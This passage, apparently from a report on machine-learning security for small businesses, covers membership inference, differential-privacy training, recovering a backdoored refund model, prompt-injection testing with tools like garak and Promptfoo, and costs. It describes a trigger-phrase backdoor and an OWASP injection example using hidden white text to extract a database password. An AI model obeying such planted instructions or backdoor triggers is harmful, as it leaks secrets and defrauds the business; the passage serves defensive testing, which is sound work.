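If the clinic trained the model only on patients with a particular disease, the attacker has learned that Anna probably has it. A filter that removes names and phone numbers from the model's output wouldn't help, because the output contained neither.

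ML Privacy Meter, a free tool from researchers at the National University of Singapore, runs attacks of this kind so owners can audit their models. The auditor needs examples known to be in the training data and others known not to be, and a company that downloaded a model rarely has these. The audit also involves training comparison models, which takes computing time.

An attack's average accuracy can hide the risk to particular people. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini and colleagues attacked a standard image classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, their method identified 8.4 percent of the training images. Given 1,000 training images and 1,000 others, it would correctly pick out 84 and wrongly pick out one. It would miss most of the training images, but the attacker could be nearly certain about the ones it picked out.

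Large language models are harder to attack this way because they are trained on most of their original text only once or a few times. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that several of these attacks did barely better than guessing on such text. A model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand customer emails is more vulnerable.

The shop could avoid much of the risk by not training on the emails. An assistant that looks up a customer's record for each reply doesn't have to memorize it, and the shop can use ordinary permissions to control which records the assistant opens.

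### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving stronger protection. δ (often around one in 100,000) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. If ε is 0.5, adding Anna's record can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from that allowance.

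Opacus, a free library from Meta, applies this to PyTorch models during training. Normally, training averages the changes that a batch of examples would make to the weights. Opacus calculates each example's change separately and shrinks any that exceed a set size, so that no single example has too much influence. It then adds random noise to the total and keeps track of the ε used so far. The separate calculations take more time and memory, and some kinds of layer must be replaced before training.

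The noise also reduces accuracy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016), which introduced the method that Opacus uses, measured the loss on a simple task, recognizing handwritten digits. The middle column below shows how sure an attacker could become that a record was in the data, starting from 50 percent. It follows from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring δ.

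| ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| No protection | 100% | 98.3% |

With ε at 8, the formal guarantee is weak, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the theoretical limit allows. The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. In the same study, accuracy on small color photographs was 73 percent at this setting, compared with about 80 percent without protection. Later methods have narrowed such gaps, but language models still lose a lot of performance. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

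The guarantee also applies to each record rather than each person. If a customer sent 40 emails and each counts as a record, an ε of 0.5 per email becomes 20 for the customer, which is practically no guarantee. To protect customers, the shop would have to limit each one's total influence on the model. If it fine-tunes a downloaded model with Opacus, it protects its own emails but not the data the original developer used.

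### Why better tools are slow to arrive

What a defender can do depends on what the defender has:

| Defender | Has the training data? | Has the weights? | Main options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Yes | Yes | Data checks, differential privacy, privacy audits, backdoor detection |
| User of an open model | Rarely | Yes | Backdoor detection, behavior tests |
| Customer of a hosted model | No | No | Behavior tests, filters on inputs and outputs |

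Most organizations are in the last two rows. They can't remove poisoned documents from data they don't have or add differential privacy to a model that someone else has finished training. The developer could do both, but the model would be less accurate and take more computing to train, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Kressel and colleagues say that vendors don't describe their training sets well, so buyers who ask about the data may learn little.

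Researchers also lack real cases to test against. Antivirus companies collect malware from infected computers, but backdoor researchers mostly plant the backdoors themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 poisoned models in their study. In TrojAI, detectors often adapted too closely to the models in one round, and small differences in how a model was trained could disrupt them. A real attacker wouldn't use the same settings as the researchers. False-positive rates are also hard to establish, because no one can be sure that a downloaded "clean" model is clean.

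### Restoring a poisoned model

Suppose the shop discovers that its model approves any refund request containing a certain odd phrase. Blocking the phrase is a sensible first step, but variations of it may still work, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found with other triggers. The shop should also stop the model from approving refunds while staff investigate.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, though a specialized method called targeted latent adversarial training has helped in tests, even without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* found that disabling the parts of the model that respond to the trigger can suppress a backdoor, but that the parts that detect a trigger don't always control what the model does next. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove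 a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance.

Going back to a version from before the poisoning is safer. If the poison came from the shop's emails, engineers have to find and remove the harmful ones, then fine-tune an earlier copy again. This requires saved versions of the model and data, the training settings, and a record of which emails went into each version. If the backdoor came with the downloaded model, they have to choose a different base model and repeat all the fine-tuning. In both cases, they also have to test the replacement and review the refunds that the poisoned model approved.

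Theft and leaks can't be reversed in this way. The shop can change a stolen password, but it can't disable a thief's copy of the weights or make someone forget a leaked medical record.

The AI Defense Matrix Catalog lists only two recovery products, partly because finding the poison and retraining the model depend on each customer's data and methods. That work suits a consultant better than a standard product. A vendor that offered to remove a backdoor would also have trouble proving it had succeeded. Demand is probably low too, since a company may never find out that its model was poisoned.

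## What can a small team use on a limited budget?

A small team can limit the most likely harms by setting up its systems carefully, and then test them with free tools. Most of the cost is staff time.

Suppose a second online shop, with only three engineers, runs three AI systems.

| System | Job | Likeliest harms |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot, on a language model that a provider hosts | Answers questions about orders | Reveals another customer's details, promises a discount that doesn't exist, runs up a large bill |
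| Fraud model, which the shop trained with XGBoost | Scores payments | Passes payments that fraudsters have adjusted, learns from frauds that nobody labeled |
| Image detector from Hugging Face | Finds damage in customers' photos of returned goods | Runs harmful code when an engineer loads it, accepts edited or borrowed photos |

This list is based on judgment, because good figures on how often small firms suffer each harm don't seem to exist. Backdoors and model extraction could also hurt the shop, but both take an attacker more work than copying a photo of a broken lamp from the web.

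### Measures that need no product

These measures come roughly in order of value for effort. The hours are estimates for the whole team.

1. **Secure the accounts (one hour).** The chatbot's software uses an API key, a secret code that lets it send requests to the model's provider at the shop's expense. Anyone who gets into the provider account can create more keys, so the account needs two-factor login. Many firms lack even this. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 43 percent of the smallest businesses required it.

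2. **Limit spending (one hour).** If each message uses 3,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, a message costs 1.5 cents. A script that sends one message a second for a weekend would cost the shop about $2,600. A monthly cap stops the loss but also lets the attacker shut down the chatbot for everyone, so the shop needs an hourly limit for each customer too.

3. **Give the chatbot few permissions (six hours).** It should look up orders with the logged-in customer's own credentials, so that the database refuses requests for anyone else's. It shouldn't be able to issue refunds or discounts. One small company told the UK survey's interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website.

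4. **Load the image detector safely (five hours).** If the publisher offers a Safetensors version, the shop should use it and leave off any setting that lets the repository run its own Python code. Some detectors come only as pickle files that PyTorch's weights-only mode refuses. An engineer can load such a file once, in a container with no network access, passwords or customer data, and convert the model to ONNX for the live system. Any harmful code then runs where it can do little damage, but a backdoor in the weights would survive the conversion. The fraud model is simpler, because XGBoost can save it as JSON.

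5. **Pin versions (two hours).** A Hugging Face repository can change after an engineer has checked it. The shop can specify one exact commit, so that its software always fetches the same files. It can also fix the versions of its Python libraries, and of the hosted model if the provider offers dated versions. Pinning holds back security fixes as well, so someone has to review the versions, perhaps monthly.

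6. **Keep logs (six hours).** For each reply, the shop should record the model version, the customer's message and the records the chatbot opened. Without these, the engineers couldn't tell whether a leak affected one customer or a thousand. The logs will contain personal data, so the shop should restrict access and delete them after a set period.

### Official guidance and what small firms do

The Australian Signals Directorate has written guidance for small businesses with New Zealand's cybersecurity agency and an Australian small-business association. It was published on January 14, 2026 (New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre, *Joint Guidance*, 2026).

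For customer-facing chatbots, the guidance recommends collecting only the data the chatbot needs. A qualified person should review any legal, medical or financial advice before anyone acts on it. The contract with the vendor should cover data protection, notice of breaches and uptime. A checklist also covers whether the vendor will train models on the business's data and whether the business knows what to do after an incident.

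Most of this costs little and suits the shop's chatbot. But the guidance is for users of cloud-based AI services, so it offers little help with a fraud model the shop trained itself or a detector it downloaded. It also doesn't recommend specific security tools.

Few firms seem to have done even this much. In the UK survey, carried out between August and December 2025, 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24 percent had security practices for AI, 38 percent planned to introduce some within a year, and 31 percent had no such plans. The results don't show which tools the firms used, and there seems to be no survey of the AI security tools that small teams use.

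### Free tools for each system

**For the chatbot,** the shop can use garak to send a wide range of known attacks with little preparation. Promptfoo is better for testing the shop's own examples, which an engineer can list in a configuration file with the expected results. Its ordinary evaluation mode, meant for checking quality, also works for security tests.

Neither tool protects the live chatbot or shows how it would hold up against an attacker who keeps adapting. The shop could add a free filter such as Meta's Prompt Guard. But if the chatbot can read only the customer's own orders and can't issue refunds, an attacker gains little from a successful injection.

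**For the fraud model,** a short script may be more useful than a library. The engineers can take 100 past frauds that the model catches and try each with every combination of five amounts, four times of day and ten merchants. A laptop can score the resulting 20,000 payments in seconds. An altered payment that gets past the model matters only if the fraud would still be worth committing. If a $900 fraud gets through only when the amount is cut to $5, the model is working as it should.

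IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) can search for combinations the script doesn't try, but it is barely maintained, and many of the altered payments it produces will be impossible in practice.

Neither the script nor ART's evasion attacks will show whether bad labels have corrupted the model during retraining. OWASP recommends checking for this by running the model on a test set. The shop can keep 1,000 payments that staff have checked by hand and compare each new version's results on them with the previous version's. This can reveal a general decline, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the set.

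ModelAudit and PickleScan can check the image detector's original file before anyone opens it. ModelAudit flags many harmless files, but dealing with a false alarm on a single download takes only a few minutes. If neither scanner can read the file, the engineers should treat it as unsafe.

The scanners don't test whether customers can fool the detector. OWASP's suggestions include simple changes such as scaling or rotating an image, so the engineers could test the detector by cropping, blurring and rotating 50 photos from past claims. ART's attacks on image detectors can wait, because a customer who sends one photo per claim can't make thousands of attempts. None of these tests deals with a genuine photo of someone else's broken lamp. For expensive claims, an employee should ask for another photo, perhaps with the order number written on paper beside the lamp.

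### Promptfoo's current terms

Promptfoo's code is free, but some of its tests depend on an online service with its own limits. In August 2026, after joining OpenAI, Promptfoo still described the project as open source and MIT-licensed. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep maintaining the free tools and supporting other companies' models.

OWASP's review quotes an older notice that made the red-teaming code proprietary, so a team that wants to copy that code into its own product should check the license files in the version it downloads.

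Promptfoo's free limit for red teaming is 10,000 probes a month, according to its *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. Unlike a garak probe, each is a single request to the system under test, so every turn of a conversation counts. Running 200 five-turn conversations five times each would use 5,000 probes, half the shop's monthly allowance. A team over the limit can't start new scans until the first of the next month, according to Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits*.

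According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, requests count toward the limit even when the team uses another model, running on its own computer, to write and judge the attacks. But the limit applies only to red teaming, so the shop can run its own examples as ordinary evaluations without using its allowance.

The tool can also send sensitive data to Promptfoo. Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and judge the replies unless the user has an OpenAI API key or a suitable ChatGPT login. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* lists the data these servers receive, including the application's purpose, the test prompts, the chatbot's replies and the user's email address. If an attack succeeds, a reply could contain a real customer's address. The shop should therefore test a copy of the chatbot that has access only to invented customers.

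The shop can use its own OpenAI key to run most of this work through its OpenAI account instead. Some tests still run only on Promptfoo's servers, including those for indirect prompt injection and for attempts to open another user's records. The shop particularly needs these two tests, but its engineers can write simple versions themselves. They should also keep real passwords out of Promptfoo's setup forms, because the forms can send whatever someone types into them.

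Turning off remote generation doesn't stop all contact with Promptfoo's servers. Usage reports, for example, have a separate setting. Promptfoo directs customers who need complete isolation to a paid version they can host on their own servers.

The shop also needs permission for testing from whoever supplies its language model. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, has a *Red Teaming* policy that bans unapproved tests for prompt injection or jailbreaks. Approval usually takes about five business days. A team that tests without it could lose its account, which would also take down its live chatbot.

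### How to test a tool before relying on it

A small team should start by testing with ordinary messages. OWASP advises testers to confirm that protections work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an attack defeated a protection or the protection never worked.

They can then collect about 100 attacks from published sets and adapt them to the shop. OWASP recommends leaving out attacks whose success wouldn't matter. For example, the shop may not mind if its chatbot writes a rude poem for someone who asks for one.

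Each attack needs a check that shows whether it worked. If the test copy contains an invented customer with the phone number 555-0142, the check can search for that exact number, so an order number won't trigger a false alarm. For a chatbot that can use tools, the check should cover actions as well as words. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses white text on a white background to instruct a support system to retrieve a database password and include it in the answer. The check for this attack looks for a use of the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside.

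The set also needs at least 200 harmless messages, preferably real ones with the personal details removed. They should include awkward cases, such as a customer writing "ignore my previous message". The engineers should send everything through the same route as live messages, run each example five times, and read all the failures and a sample of the passes.

**The rule of three** shows how much a clean result proves. If a tool misses a share *p* of attacks, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

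(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Independent trials with no misses | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

With one miss in 100 trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 percent. The same calculation works for false alarms. If a filter passes all 200 harmless messages, it could still wrongly block up to 1.5 percent of real ones. For a chatbot that receives 20,000 messages a month, that is up to 300 messages.

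Running 20 attacks five times each doesn't count as 100 independent trials, because runs of the same prompt tend to have the same result. Testing 100 rewordings of one trick doesn't count as 100 independent trials either. Repeated runs help catch attacks that work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 runs, compared with 41 percent in five, so the engineers could run the ten most dangerous attacks 30 times each.

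The rule also holds only if future attacks resemble those tested, so a 3 percent limit doesn't mean 97 percent of determined attackers will fail.

To test a file scanner, the engineers should run it on several models they already trust, some published malicious samples and a deliberately damaged file. They should keep the samples in the container and never load them elsewhere. If the automated check accepts the damaged file, it is treating files it can't read as safe.

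OWASP recommends repeating tests regularly, and at least before each release. A change of model, instructions or filter can undo an earlier result.

### What it costs

The cost of one round of chatbot tests is:

cost = prompts × runs × tokens per run × price per token + staff hours × hourly cost

Suppose the shop has 300 prompts (100 attacks and 200 harmless messages) and runs each five times. Each run uses 4,000 tokens, including those for a second model that judges the reply. At $5 per million tokens, the tokens cost 300 × 5 × 4,000 × $0.000005 = $30. Four hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour adds $300.

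The $5 is an assumed average, since prices vary by model and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The shop can substitute its provider's current rates, but even at $25 per million tokens, the model would cost $150. The cost of a conversation grows faster than its number of turns, because the software usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. A five-turn conversation can use up to three times as many tokens as five separate messages.

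With four rounds of tests, the first year might look like this:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that need no product | 21 | $1,575 |
| Chatbot tests, including 12 hours to write them | 28 | $2,220 |
| Fraud model tests, including 10 hours to write them | 18 | $1,350 |
| Image detector checks | 8 | $600 |
| **Total** | **75** | **$5,745** |

Each engineer would spend about three working days on this over the year. Only $120 of the total goes to the model's provider.

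A managed filter looks much cheaper. Microsoft lets customers check 5,000 text records a month free with Azure AI Content Safety, the service that includes Prompt Shields. A record is up to 1,000 characters, so a 7,500-character document counts as eight. Turbo360, a software vendor, lists the paid rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records. At that rate, checking 20,000 short chatbot messages a month would cost $7.60, or about $91 a year. Checking a 7,500-character document with every message as well would bring the total to about $821 a year. The shop can skip checking its own help pages, because customers can't edit them.

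The free allowance would run out after about a week at this volume. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* says that the service slows or limits requests once a free user reaches the limit. The shop would have to decide beforehand whether unchecked messages go through or wait.

Few commercial testing products have published prices, but Confident AI, the company behind DeepTeam, lists its prices in *Pricing that scales*. The free plan allows two users and five test runs a week, and the next plan costs $200 a month.

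| Option | Price per year | What it leaves to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools for all three systems | $120 for tokens | Writing the tests, running them and reading the results |
| Microsoft's filter | $91 to $821 | Testing the filter, handling false alarms, protecting the other two systems |
| Confident AI's $200 plan | $2,400 | Supplying examples, judging failures, protecting the other two systems |
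| Promptfoo Enterprise | On request | Depends on the contract |

Confident AI's plan is mainly for testing and monitoring quality, so its price is only a rough guide to what a security product would cost.

### When paying makes sense

A filter's false alarms can cost far more than its subscription. If it wrongly blocks 1 percent of 20,000 messages a month and a support worker spends five minutes sorting out each one, that adds up to 200 hours a year. At $25 an hour, the false alarms cost $5,000, compared with $91 for the filter.

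If the filter stops half of the losses from prompt injection, it pays for itself only when those losses would otherwise exceed about $10,000 a year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, that figure falls to about $1,200. The shop probably wouldn't lose even that much through its restricted chatbot. A filter would be easier to justify if the chatbot read documents from strangers or could issue refunds. For refunds, though, a rule that they go only to the original card should come first.

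Confident AI's $2,400 price would pay for 32 hours of an engineer's time, more than the 28 hours budgeted for all the chatbot tests. A testing platform makes more sense for a company with several chatbots, or one whose customers demand regular security reports. OpenAI's *Red teaming* offers a managed service only to enterprise customers and points other developers to Promptfoo.

Before letting the chatbot pay refunds, the shop would do better to hire an experienced tester for a few days. In FAR.AI's tests, an expert's jailbreaks worked far more often than random combinations of the same techniques. The tester could also try to get past the payment rules, which a general set of jailbreak prompts won't test.

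The shop may also need to pay someone to respond to alerts. OWASP lets testers consider detection and response when judging whether a successful attack is acceptable, but an overnight alert is little use if all three engineers are asleep. In the UK survey, 44 percent of the smallest businesses already had an outside cybersecurity provider, and smaller organizations valued having someone to act outside working hours. The shop could ask such a provider to watch its spending and access alerts, and give it written instructions for switching off the chatbot.
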